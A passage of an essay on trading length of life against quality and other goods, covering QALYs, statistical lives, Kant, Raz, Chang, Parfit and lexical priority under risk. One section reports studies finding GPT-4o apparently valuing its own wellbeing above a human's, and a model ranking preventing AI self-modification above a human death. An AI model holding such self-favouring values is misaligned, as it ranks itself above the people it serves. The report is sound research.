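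A refusal to trade may not express a preference about health. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* notes that it could be a protest against the exercise, and experimenters have studied trades that people think nobody should make. People who object to a trade may still make it. In *'Like holding the axe on who should live or not'*, adults and adolescents valued the health of an imaginary ten-year-old. They found it horrible to shorten a child's life, but most did so to spare the child a severe condition.

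An interviewer could learn more about the resident in pain by offering her ten years with the pain or ten without it. If she chooses the years without pain, she uses pain to break ties between lives of equal length. If she is indifferent, pain has zero weight for her. The time trade-off gives her state a weight of 1 in both cases. In one of the designs that Peasgood and colleagues studied, respondents answer a similar question, choosing between two states of equal length, before they are offered a shorter life.

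### The case for counting years alone

Suppose two people need the same organ, and either would live ten more years with it. One has used a wheelchair since childhood, and the health service counts each year of her life as 0.8 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Saving her yields 8 QALYs and saving the other patient yields 10, so a service that maximises QALYs gives the organ to the other patient. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because her disability makes her life harder and then also lowers her priority for treatment. If the service counted only years of life, the two patients would have equal priority.

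Relatives and professionals often overestimate how much life a patient would give up for better health. Among the surrogates who answered for Tsevat's patients, 20% set the weight too low by at least 0.25, the equivalent of three months in a year. Members of the general public have to imagine a condition to give it a weight, and Rubin explains why they may imagine it badly. A woman who has used a wheelchair all her life, and values her life as much as anyone does, can therefore reasonably object when a stranger's guess lowers the weight it is given.

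The equal-value life year is a response to this objection. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, adopted a version of it in 2018. Every year that a treatment adds to a life counts the same, whoever receives it. If the treatment improves years that the patient would have lived anyway, the improvement counts at the usual quality weights. The table uses a weight of 0.8 for the disability and 1 for each added year. (The institute uses an average weight for the population, slightly below 1.)

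| Treatment | Years alone | QALYs | Equal-value life years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years for a patient without a disability | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten more years for a patient with the disability | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| A cure for the disability in someone who will live ten years anyway | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten more years together with the cure | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two transplant patients count equally under this measure, and a cure still counts as a benefit, but only if the patient would have lived anyway. A drug that adds ten years and removes the disability scores the same as one that adds ten years and leaves it, although the patient may much prefer the first. The total can also depend on how the treatment is divided. If one drug saves her life (10) and a second then cures her (2), the total is 12. A single drug that did both would score only 10, though it would leave her in the same health.

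Counting years alone avoids this inconsistency, but it gives no value to a hearing aid, a hip replacement or pain relief in the last week of life unless the treatment delays death. Disabled people want many of these treatments too. Taking the weights from people who have adapted to a condition would cause a milder form of the same problem, because if they rated their state at 0.98, a cure they would welcome would be given very little value.

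The complaint about the transplant is about comparing people. It supports counting ten more years for her as much as ten for someone else, but it doesn't imply that she or the service must be indifferent to how she spends them. The firefighter who would risk an earlier death to keep his voice is choosing only for himself, which doesn't imply that a man without a voice has less claim to an ambulance. A service can therefore reject quality weights when it decides whom to save and still use them when it helps one patient choose between treatments. It will need some other way to decide how much to spend on saving lives and how much on hip replacements.

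### Putting a price on small risks

Governments also have to compare lives with money. Suppose each of the 100,000 people in a town would pay $90 for a measure that reduced their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The measure would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $9 million for it. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life:

$90 ÷ (1/100,000) = $9 million.

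It is an exchange rate for small risks. Nobody in the town has agreed to die for $9 million, and most would presumably refuse.

If filters on a power station cost $20 million and would prevent three deaths, their benefit is $27 million and they pass the test. If they would also relieve 5,000 people's asthma, but nobody has estimated what that is worth, the relief counts as zero. This makes no difference at $20 million, but if the filters cost $30 million, they fail by $3 million, even if each of the 5,000 would have paid $1,000 for the relief.

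In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two common air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, in its economic analysis of a rule for gas turbines. It argued that its earlier figures had implied more certainty than the science supported, and said it would still consider the effects on health. But if filters cost $20 million and would prevent three deaths, an analysis that prices only the filters shows a cost of $20 million and a benefit of zero. The text may still mention the deaths, and an official can take them into account, but they no longer affect the total. Uncertainty doesn't seem a good reason to leave them out, because an uncertain benefit can still be clearly above zero. If the filters might prevent anywhere from one death to five, and each is valued at $9 million, the benefit lies between $9 million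 and $45 million.

Conversely, the care-home planner counts lives but gives money no weight of its own. Still, the last £1,000 in its budget saves 0.05 of a life, so it will pay at most about £20,000 to save one more life. That limit depends on the size of the budget, not on what anyone would pay to be safer.

### Exchange rates inferred from language models

Researchers have recently used choices to infer how large language models trade lives against each other and against other goods. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and made them choose one from each pair. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and puts the probability of choosing x over y at

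Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further apart the two averages, the more reliably the model picks the higher one. In the largest models, preferences ran in a circle less than 1% of the time.

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of each good X and fitted the curve a·ln(N) + b. If a = 1 for two goods and their values of b differ by 2.3, one unit of the good with the higher b is worth about ten of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. They reported that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American.

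A logarithmic curve is an odd way to value lives, because it makes going from 1 life to 10 worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An agent that maximised expected value on this curve would be indifferent between saving about 32 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1,000 people or one. The planner would take the chance, because it saves about 500 people on average.

The striking exchange rates also depend on forcing a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When the scale had no midpoint, unequal preferences returned. The neutral answers may not be the true ones, since developers may have trained the model to give them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of choices and found that between 48.2% and 100% of their stated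 preferences were neutral when neutrality was allowed. It counted both "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as neutral, but "Equal Preference" implies an exchange rate, while "Depends" may mean that there isn't one.

Changing the task changes the rates as well. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar choices to five models in five settings. One was a bare question, and in the others the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. For human life against a large sum of money, it was 1.89 times as large. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification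 above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when answering the bare question.

Trhlik and colleagues calculate those ratios by dividing one utility by another after setting "no change" to zero, so a small shift in a utility close to zero can produce an enormous ratio. The median is less vulnerable to this than their more extreme figures. The ratios also compare utilities, not the numbers of lives a model would exchange. The finding that a model's trade-offs vary with its task doesn't depend on these details, because the rankings changed too.

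Other tests show a similar split between stable and unstable results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between financial risks rarely produced circular preferences, but were less consistent when economically irrelevant features of the question changed. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' dollar valuations fit together. If a model values one offer at $50 and another at $30, its price for accepting the worse one instead should be $20. The models' answers didn't fit together in this way.

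Even a stable ranking might not influence anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The models were told that if their work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

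The models could have done better work, because when Zhou and Ackerman just urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The promised outcomes also had some effect. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred the models' work over work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that training rather than the models' own rankings.

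## Arguments that some goods should not be given up for more life

Health economists who ask people to trade length of life against quality of life expect most of them to accept some exchange. Suppose an interviewer asks Mrs Evans whether she would take two more years of life if she could never see her daughter again. She refuses, and says that no number of years would be enough. An agent that valued only its own survival would accept the offer for a single extra day. Several well-known arguments suggest that Mrs Evans is right to refuse.

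She may mean that her daughter's company and the extra years are incomparable, that the company is better than any number of years without it, or that it is wrong even to work out how many years her daughter is worth.

Only the claim that the company is better gives her a reason to refuse. If the company and the years are incomparable, the years are not worse, and she would make no mistake by taking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one theory on which either choice between incomparable options is justified, and another on which neither is, so neither theory supports refusing over accepting. A rule against weighing her daughter against the years isn't enough by itself to determine which she should choose.

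It also matters in what respect the care-home planner compares visits with extra years. Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, argues that every comparison needs a "covering value", since nothing is simply better than something else. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present, but not for writing on a blackboard. The planner's standard is the number of residents alive, which makes the comparison easy. Relatives who reply that the two can't be compared may only mean that she has chosen the wrong standard.

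### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a community of rational beings who live under laws they give themselves. Everything in it has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it. Things that serve common human needs have a market price, and things that merely please us, such as wit or a lively imagination, have an "affective price". Only morality, and humanity in so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity, which means that nothing equivalent can replace it.

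Kant does not distinguish between the things that Mrs Evans might mean. He writes that dignity is "infinitely far above all price", that its worth is incomparable, and that comparing it with a price would assail its holiness. But placing dignity above price is already a comparison, so by "incomparable" he seems to mean "far better", as when a critic calls a pianist incomparable.

The distinction protects fewer goods than the relatives might hope. Warmth serves a need, so it has a market price, and music has at most an affective price. Kant's examples of things with inner worth are keeping promises and being kind on principle. If the home promised Mrs Evans a weekly visit when she moved in, then for Kant, keeping that promise has an inner worth that the pleasure of the visit lacks.

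A longer life isn't on Kant's list either. Dignity belongs to rational beings, not to the number of years they live, and Kant says we should think of such a being as an end that we must never act against, rather than as something to bring about. The planner tries to bring about as many living residents as possible, and treats one resident's recovery as making up exactly for another's death. Kant gives a reason to object to this attitude, but it isn't clear that he gives a reason to lift the ban on visits. If visitors endanger the other residents, the ban can be defended as protecting people who also have dignity.

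Something with no equivalent can also be worth more or less than something else. In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Reiff (2013) imagines a world in which everything is replaceable, including people. If a careless driver killed a man's wife, someone with the same memories and attitudes could take her place. Reiff argues that nobody there would have a reason to be attached to one person rather than to the whole set of replacements. He concludes that morality as we know it requires us to treat important values as incomparable, but he considers this a presupposition we accept or reject, not a truth about value.

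His example shows why replaceability would be disturbing, but a person can be irreplaceable without being incomparable, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Griffin. If a man's house is on fire with his wife and a family portrait inside, he cannot replace either, but he still knows which to save.

### The witness and the gallows

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant quotes Juvenal's lines about a witness threatened with the tyrant's bull. He uses them to show how strongly duty can move us when we add no thought of reward or heroism.

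Earlier in the book, Kant imagines a man who says his lust is irresistible. The man would surely control himself if he knew he would be hanged outside the house as soon as he had satisfied his lust. Kant then asks whether the same man could refuse to give false evidence against an honourable person if his ruler threatened to hang him for refusing. The man might not be sure he would refuse, but he would have to admit that he could. Kant thinks the man knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to.

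This is mainly an argument about freedom. Its premise is that the man ought to refuse, and its conclusion is that love of life can't compel him to lie. Someone who thinks survival matters more than honesty would reject the premise, and the gallows example gives them no reason to accept it.

In his other example, Kant suggests telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man under pressure from powerful people to help slander an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn. The man turns down gifts and rank. His friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, and a prince threatens his freedom and his life. Finally his family, facing poverty, beg him to give in. Kant expects the boy's approval to grow into veneration as the man's losses and dangers increase, and he writes that virtue here is "worth so much only because it costs so much".

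Many readers will share the boy's admiration, which is some evidence that honesty can matter more than life. But the boy admires the man because he gives up life, friends and family, which are worth a great deal. The man sacrifices company as well as safety, and Kant ranks duty above both, so his ranking doesn't support putting company above survival.

### Selling a friend

Joseph Raz's argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is about companionship. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, explains it with the example of an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Most people would refuse such an offer and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz holds that these reactions are part of friendship because the social conventions that define it require them, so someone who would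 sell a friend has a different kind of relationship.

Raz thinks it can be acceptable to lose friends for money indirectly. Someone can take a better-paid job in a distant city, knowing that some friendships won't last, without insulting anyone. Similarly, many people accept higher wages for working with substances that cause cancer, but would not take a lump sum in exchange for being exposed to them. Raz thinks the direct exchange has a symbolic meaning that the indirect one lacks.

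He then asks what friends must believe about friendship and money if their refusal expresses respect. They can't think friendship is worse than money or exactly as good. If they thought it was better, they should be happy to buy friends, but they aren't. Raz concludes that they must think the two are incomparable, and that nobody without this belief can have friends.

Chang finds this hard to accept. If she judges that Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar, she doesn't stop being Eve's friend. Nor does someone who has never thought about the question lose all her friends by answering it wrongly. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable can't express a higher regard for either one.

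The unwillingness to buy friends has other explanations. A person might want above all to avoid directly exchanging friendship and money, and only then prefer friendship, so she would refuse to trade in either direction while still thinking friendship better. Raz concedes that this ranking fits people's choices but denies that most people think this way, because most people don't regard those who pursue money instead of friends as acting against reason. Chang replies that they sometimes should. Someone who has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries would be making a mistake if he could have either and chose the luxuries. She also suspects that we refuse to buy friends partly because we can't. If God offered a lonely yacht owner a shared history with a friend in return for the yacht, the owner would do well to accept.

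Even if Chang's objections are right, a friend may still have to turn down the billionaire, whatever she believes about comparability. *What money can't buy* also rejects Raz's argument for incomparability, and reworks it into a claim about what a friend must recognise when making comparisons. The reason for refusing seems more likely to lie there, since Eve would be hurt to find a spreadsheet with her price on it, even if the price was very high.

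### From money to years of life

Raz's argument doesn't carry over easily from money to years of life. Chang explains that "money" here stands only for what she calls mere market goods, such as a new car or a cruise. If the million dollars would pay for an operation to save her mother's life, she would be comparing the friendship with her mother's life, and nobody in the debate claims that a friend must refuse the money in that case. Raz wants to protect both life and friendship from the market.

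The conventions also seem different. Suppose the billionaire offers a dying woman of thirty a drug that would give her forty more years if she never speaks to Eve again. If she accepts, Eve may be heartbroken, but Eve would hardly conclude that they had never been friends, and might well have begged her to take the drug. If the drug gave her only one more afternoon, Eve could reasonably feel betrayed. Our judgement depends on how much time the drug gives, which it shouldn't if friendship required people to refuse every such offer.

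Some relationships may come with a stricter rule. Many people would say that a father who permanently abandoned his small child to gain ten years of life had failed as a father, and mountaineers might say something similar about a climber who cut a companion's rope to save himself. But the child and the companion are owed protection, which friends usually don't owe each other. The rule is also about abandoning someone, so it wouldn't apply to a resident who agreed to fewer visits.

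Even where the argument applies, it wouldn't persuade a survival-only agent. Raz says that people who care more about money than about friends are "neither mistaken nor do they commit a wrong", but are incapable of having friends. On this view, an agent that would abandon anyone for an extra day of life can't have friends either. Because it places no value on friendship itself, it has no reason to mind this unless lacking friends shortens its life.

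Elizabeth Anderson discusses a case in which someone can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In Anderson's view, we ordinarily reason about such a choice by considering what we owe to our mothers and our friends, not which is worth more. She argues that if comparing the overall values of the mother's life and the friendship would serve no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is more valuable.

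A manager who approached the visits in this way might decide that she owes Mrs Evans a chance to see her daughter and owes the neighbours reasonable protection from infection. She might meet both obligations by having the visitors wear masks. This is often a better way to decide than looking for an exchange rate. But if no arrangement meets both obligations, she has to decide which is stronger. In a related reply, Chang argues that a comparison can be useful as one part of a decision, and that it requires neither a common unit nor a duty to maximise anything.

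### Haydn and the oyster

According to the argument from higher goods, no amount of extra life can make up for some losses of quality. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if people who know both well would not give up the first for any quantity of the second that their nature is capable of.

The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart later imagined a creature like an oyster, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that a long enough life of this kind would contain more value than a very long and excellent human life. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he didn't think that was a good reason to reject it. In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp turned the example into a choice. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph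 Haydn, who was successful, cheerful and admired and died at 77, or the life of an oyster, which has only the mildest sensual pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes.

Adding up the value of each year favours the oyster if it lives long enough. If a year as Haydn has a weight of 1 and a year as the oyster has a weight of 0.001, the oyster's total equals that of Haydn's 77 years after 77,000 years. Any smaller weight above zero only delays this.

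Most people who hear the example choose Haydn. They can defend the choice by saying that additional years can be worth less and less. Suppose the oyster's first thousand years are worth 1 and each further thousand is worth half as much as the thousand before. The total never reaches 2, which is far below Haydn's 77. This defence compares the two lives on a single scale and treats nothing in either as infinitely valuable. It is also better than saying that the oyster's life has no value, because the example stipulates a little pleasure.

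It is hard to explain why the later years should count for less. People get bored, but the oyster doesn't, and its eleventh millennium feels exactly like its first. Yet on these figures the eleventh is worth about a thousandth as much. Counting every year equally avoids this problem, but it implies that a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's.

In "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" (1986), Derek Parfit imagined a similar choice for a single person. He could live either a "Century of Ecstasy", a hundred years of extremely high quality, or a "Drab Eternity", an endless life in which every day would be just worth living and the only good things would be muzak and potatoes. An agent that values only survival would choose the eternity. Parfit thought that the century would be better for him, even though the value of the drab days would add up without limit.

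His judgement is attractive, but two things may distort it. The example requires the drab life to be worth living, but we tend to imagine being bored by the muzak, and a life of unbearable boredom would not be worth living. We also may not care much about someone a million years from now who has none of our memories or plans, even if he is the same person. So on Parfit's own view of what matters in survival, we might prefer the century because the later years are distant, not because they are drab.

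### How high a higher good has to be

Neither the Haydn example nor the Century of Ecstasy shows that every bit of a higher good is better than any amount of life without it. The care-home relatives would need a claim like that to defend each visit. Griffin's "discontinuity" is weaker than the "trumping" he also describes. In one form of discontinuity, enough of one good outranks any amount of another. For example, a resident might refuse any number of extra years spent completely alone, but give up her second weekly visit for a few more months.

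Chang gives a good reason to prefer the weaker claim. She imagines a friendship with the local butcher, made up of slightly forced remarks about the weather and each other's children. This friendship has some value, but not more than a million dollars' worth of market goods. So even if friendship is a higher kind of good than money, some friendships are worth less than some sums of money.

She gives the name "emphatically better" to a particular good, such as her friendship with Eve, that is better than a particular amount of something else and would still be better if that amount were increased without limit. If no sum could make up for losing Eve, the friendship is emphatically better than a million dollars. It doesn't follow that the chats with the butcher are. Chang notes that her account is very close to Griffin's discontinuity. (Both kinds of ranking become harder to defend when choices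 involve small risks or many small steps.)

The same reasoning counts against putting survival first. Chang asks whether three seconds of a human life are intrinsically better than a lifetime of the pleasures of eating. They would have to be if any amount of survival outranked every amount of anything else. An agent that values only survival goes further and gives those pleasures no weight.

To apply Chang's test to Mrs Evans, we would have to ask whether she would refuse two years, twenty years and two thousand years. Her answer may depend on what those years contained. In two thousand years she could make many friends, and perhaps have another family, so she might accept them for the company rather than for the longer life. If the years had to be solitary, she could more plausibly refuse any number of them.

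### Dying for someone else

People sometimes die for their children, friends, country or faith, and we rarely think they have misunderstood what life is worth. If survival were the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, anyone who gave up her life for something else would be making a mistake.

An agent that counts lives can accept some of these deaths. Suppose a lifeboatman takes a 50% risk of drowning to rescue four people who will otherwise die, and he can save them only if he survives. On average he saves two lives and loses half of one, so the care-home planner would send him. His action is evidence against valuing only one's own survival, but not against valuing only the survival of as many people as possible.

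Deaths that save nobody are the better examples. If the ruler in Kant's story can easily find another false witness, the honourable man will die whatever the first witness does. A witness who refuses to lie then dies without saving anyone, so the planner would advise him to lie. Anyone who thinks the witness may rightly refuse has to value something besides the number of survivors.

Kant is more cautious about self-sacrifice than the popular argument is. He writes that most people admire someone who dies rescuing others from a shipwreck, but that our esteem for the rescuer is weakened by the thought that he may have neglected a duty to himself. Kant finds dying for one's country a more decisive example, but he still doubts whether anybody has a perfect duty to volunteer for it. He fully approves of giving up one's life only when staying alive would mean breaking an indispensable duty.

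The argument is also weaker than it seems if it shows only that these people aren't confused. A clear-headed person can die for a worthless cause, and though his death is good evidence that he values the cause, it can't show that the cause is valuable. The planner isn't confused either, since its preferences are consistent. To use the martyrs against the planner, we have to judge that at least some of them were right, and people who already put survival first will disagree.

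Most people do make that judgement about a mother who dies for her child, but they aren't judging that the two lives are incomparable. If she thinks she ought to save the child, she treats the child's life as having the stronger claim on her. She doesn't have to put everything about the child above her own life, and she wouldn't die to save his football trophy. She may still think it strange to have deliberated at all. Bernard Williams wrote that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he first checks that morality permits him to choose his wife.

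### Forbidden trades in the laboratory

Psychologists have found that people often object to considering some trades as well as to making them. The first two of the five studies in "The Psychology of the Unthinkable" (2000), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, concerned what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value against money. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Others read a version in which he had one liver for transplant and had to choose between two dying boys. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

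Participants thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose which of two boys would get the liver, but worse of him for taking his time when he had to choose between Johnny and the money, even if he finally saved Johnny. We would expect this reaction from people who believe that the comparison itself is wrong, but also from people who think the answer is obvious. To them, a man who needs an hour to decide whether a child is worth more than new equipment seems not to appreciate the child's worth.

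The participants' reaction doesn't show that Robert should have decided quickly. The hospital may also need the money for nurses who would save three more children, in which case he is choosing between some lives and others, even though the description mentions only money. An administrator who refused to think about this might win the participants' approval but let more children die.

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such refusals in "Protected Values" (1997). They used questionnaires to find people who rejected actions such as destroying natural forests or causing species to die out, however great the benefits. They called a value "protected" if people thought they should not trade it for anything else, especially money. People with such values tended to be angry at the idea of a trade and to believe that the prohibition was a moral obligation. They also tended to regard a small violation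 as just as wrong as a large one.

Insensitivity to quantity makes more sense in a rule about what one may do, such as a rule against selling friends, than in a view about how good something is. If Mrs Evans values her daughter's visits, losing fifty should be worse than losing one. Someone who calls both losses equally unacceptable may be objecting to the sale rather than measuring the loss.

In "How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?" (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner tested whether people meant these refusals literally. They asked participants to think of counterexamples and varied how large and how likely the harm was. Many people who had ruled out a trade for any benefit changed their answer when they thought of a large enough benefit, or when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Their first answers had apparently meant something closer to refusing any benefit they could think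 of.

Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001) studied choices among three kinds of good: ordinary commodities, "currencies" that stand in for commodities, and "noncommodities" such as friendship, which lose value if people trade them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants tended to choose the noncommodities, and found it easiest to choose between a noncommodity and a currency. Beattie and Barlas infer that people follow a rule in such cases instead of calculating. But a choice can also be easy because one option is much better, as in Chang's comparison of Eve's friendship with a dollar.

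These findings weaken arguments that rely on what people say they would never do. If Mill's judges, or Mrs Evans, say they would not accept any quantity of something else in exchange, a sceptic can ask whether they have considered very large quantities. The findings do less to show that the refusals are wrong. Someone who drops such a refusal after thinking of a counterexample may have corrected an exaggeration or abandoned a sound principle under pressure. If a witness would refuse $1,000 to lie but accept $10 million, it does not follow that lying for $10 million is justified.

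## What a refusal to trade does to choice under risk

Many of the people Baron and Leshner questioned dropped an absolute refusal once the harm became unlikely enough. In the care home, harm is nearly always uncertain. Mrs Evans's daughter may bring an infection with her, but she probably won't. Anyone who refuses to trade one good for another has to decide what to do about a small chance of losing the first.

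### Survival first, company second

Suppose a new planner takes over the home. Unlike the old one, it cares about company for its own sake, but company affects its choice only when the options are equally good for survival. In Griffin's term, survival trumps company. Philosophers also call this lexical priority, because a dictionary likewise orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

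Let s(A) be the expected number of survivors under policy A and c(A) the expected hours of company. The new planner prefers A to B if and only if

s(A) > s(B), or s(A) = s(B) and c(A) > c(B).

This ranking is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two policies with the same third one shrinks the differences between them without reversing any. But it violates continuity. For a single resident, the possible outcomes are life with visits (1, 1), life without visits (1, 0) and death (0, 0). A gamble with probability p of life with visits, and death otherwise, is worth (p, p). If p is below 1, the gamble offers a lower chance of survival than guaranteed life without visits, so the planner rejects it. If p is 1, the planner prefers it. Continuity requires some p at which the planner is indifferent, and there isn't one. The old planner satisfied continuity because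 it was indifferent between life with visits and life without them.

No ordinary utility function can therefore represent the new planner's preferences. Treating death as infinitely bad doesn't help. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a minute chance. An infinite loss multiplied by any of these chances is still infinite, so all three drugs rank as equally good.

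A list of numbers works better. In 1954 Melvin Hausner developed a version of expected utility theory in which each outcome has several utilities in a fixed order. The agent calculates the expected value of each utility separately and compares the lists in dictionary order. The drugs then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and something very close to (0, 0), and the doctor chooses the third.

These lists contain no exchange rate. As Martin Smith notes, adding any multiple of the first number to the second leaves the preferences unchanged. The new planner would make the same choices whether its second number were c or c plus a million times s, because it compares second numbers only when survival is equal.

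### The idle second tier

The new planner would run the home almost exactly as the old one would, though it sounds kinder. Company affects its choice only when two policies have exactly equal expected survival, which hardly ever happens.

Suppose the planner forecasts survival to the nearest thousandth of a percentage point, and the difference between two policies is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 possible values from −0.5 to 0.5 points. The policies then tie about once in a thousand comparisons, and one more decimal place makes ties ten times rarer. The planner would even spend the music budget on a more precise forecast, since it ranks any chance that the forecast will save a life above all the music.

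The old planner divided its budget between safety and heating in the way that saved the most lives. Every other division saves fewer lives, including any that spends money on music. The new planner values music, but only as a way to choose between divisions that save equally many lives. Since no other division saves as many, it makes exactly the same choice as the old planner.

Some ties do occur. If the planner has no evidence about whether blue or yellow walls are healthier, it can paint the lounge whichever colour the residents enjoy. But a single weak study linking yellow walls to poor sleep would make it choose blue, even if they preferred yellow.

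So love almost never affects the choices of an agent that puts survival first and love second, and an observer would find it very hard to distinguish that agent from one that values only survival. The agent may still value company in the sense that philosophers such as Scheffler describe, and regret every visit it cancels, but its regret would not benefit the residents.

An agent that puts love first has the same trouble in reverse. Suppose the relatives appoint a planner that ranks company first and survival second. Each resident who survives the year has 100 hours of company with visits and 20 hours without them, mostly with staff. Counting only the survivors' hours, the ban gives 189 × 20 = 3,780 hours. The visits give more than that as long as 38 residents survive, so this planner would allow them even if the epidemic killed 162 of the 200. Survival has a derived value for the planner,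 because the dead have no company. But its separate concern for survival almost never affects its choice, because two policies hardly ever give exactly the same amount of company.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, makes a similar point about a view of Parfit's called Perfectionism. On this view, losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if the change brings great benefits of lesser kinds. A donor who applies the view to every chance, however small, will give all his money to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living, as long as his gift might produce one masterpiece. Almost anyone might produce one if somebody paid for the training, so training artists could use up all his money.

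### Ignoring small differences in survival

The obvious fix is for the new planner to ignore small differences in survival rates. Suppose it treats two rates as equal if they are less than 0.05 percentage points apart, which in this home means one life every ten years. It then compares three policies.

| Policy | Survival | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | 94.00% | Least |
| Weekly visits | 93.97% | More |
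| Daily visits | 93.94% | Most |

Weekly visits beat monthly ones because the survival rates differ by only 0.03 points and weekly visits give the residents more company. Daily visits beat weekly ones for the same reason. But monthly and daily visits differ by 0.06 points, too much to ignore, so monthly visits beat daily ones. The preferences are circular, like those of the stamp collector.

A smaller tolerance has the same effect, because the steps can always be smaller too. If the planner compared each new policy only with the last one, a hundred steps of 0.03 percentage points would lower survival from 94% to 91%. That is six more deaths a year, which the planner would have refused to accept in a single step.

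The planner could avoid the circle by sorting survival rates into fixed bands, such as 94.00 to 94.05, and treating all rates in a band as equal. But then a difference of 0.001 points outranks any amount of company if it crosses a boundary, and a difference of 0.04 points within a band is ignored. The bands also violate independence. Suppose policy A gives 94.04% survival and policy B gives 94.01% with more company. The planner prefers B because both rates are in the same band. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen policy takes effect or the home falls back on a third policy with 93.98% survival. The overall rates are 94.01% for A and 93.995% for B, which is now in the band below. The planner therefore switches to A, even though the coin toss affects both options in the same way.

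### How much risk an absolute rule allows

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a related problem for absolute moral rules in a 2006 paper. In their example, a skier is about to cause several deaths, and the only way to prevent them is to kill him. Suppose a rule forbids killing him if he is innocent, meaning that he intends no harm, however many people would die. Nobody can be sure what he intends, so the rule needs a limit, and we might allow the killing if the chance of innocence is below 10%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 9% chance of being innocent. The rule permits killing either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 17%, which is above the limit, so the rule also seems to forbid killing both.

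Huemer extends the problem to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority over another, and he considers three responses to risk. If the priority applies to any risk, it determines every decision, as it did for the new planner. If it applies only when the harm is certain, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. If it applies above some threshold, the theory violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", under which it is right to do both A and B if each is right whether or not you do the other.

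The visits show how quickly small risks add up. If each of the 200 residents has a weekly visit, there are 10,400 visits a year. Together they cause about one death on average, so each visit has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of causing a death. A planner that ignored any risk below one in 1,000 would allow each visit if it considered them one at a time, even though a year of visits has about a 65% chance of causing at least one death.

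The planner could instead apply its threshold to the whole year. Huemer objects with the example of courts that punish defendants only when the chance that they are innocent is a thousandth of whatever threshold we choose. This policy seems more than cautious enough, but over millions of trials the courts would almost certainly punish someone innocent. A threshold for the whole series of trials would therefore require closing the courts.

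A third possibility is to limit the risk to each person. A resident who has 52 visits a year runs a risk of about 0.5%, which a reasonable limit might allow. This works well for the care home, but Huemer shows that it can give very bad results elsewhere. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or he can let a computer choose at random one of ten cities to destroy, each with a million civilians. The limit rules out shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because no civilian had more than a 10% chance of being in the chosen one.

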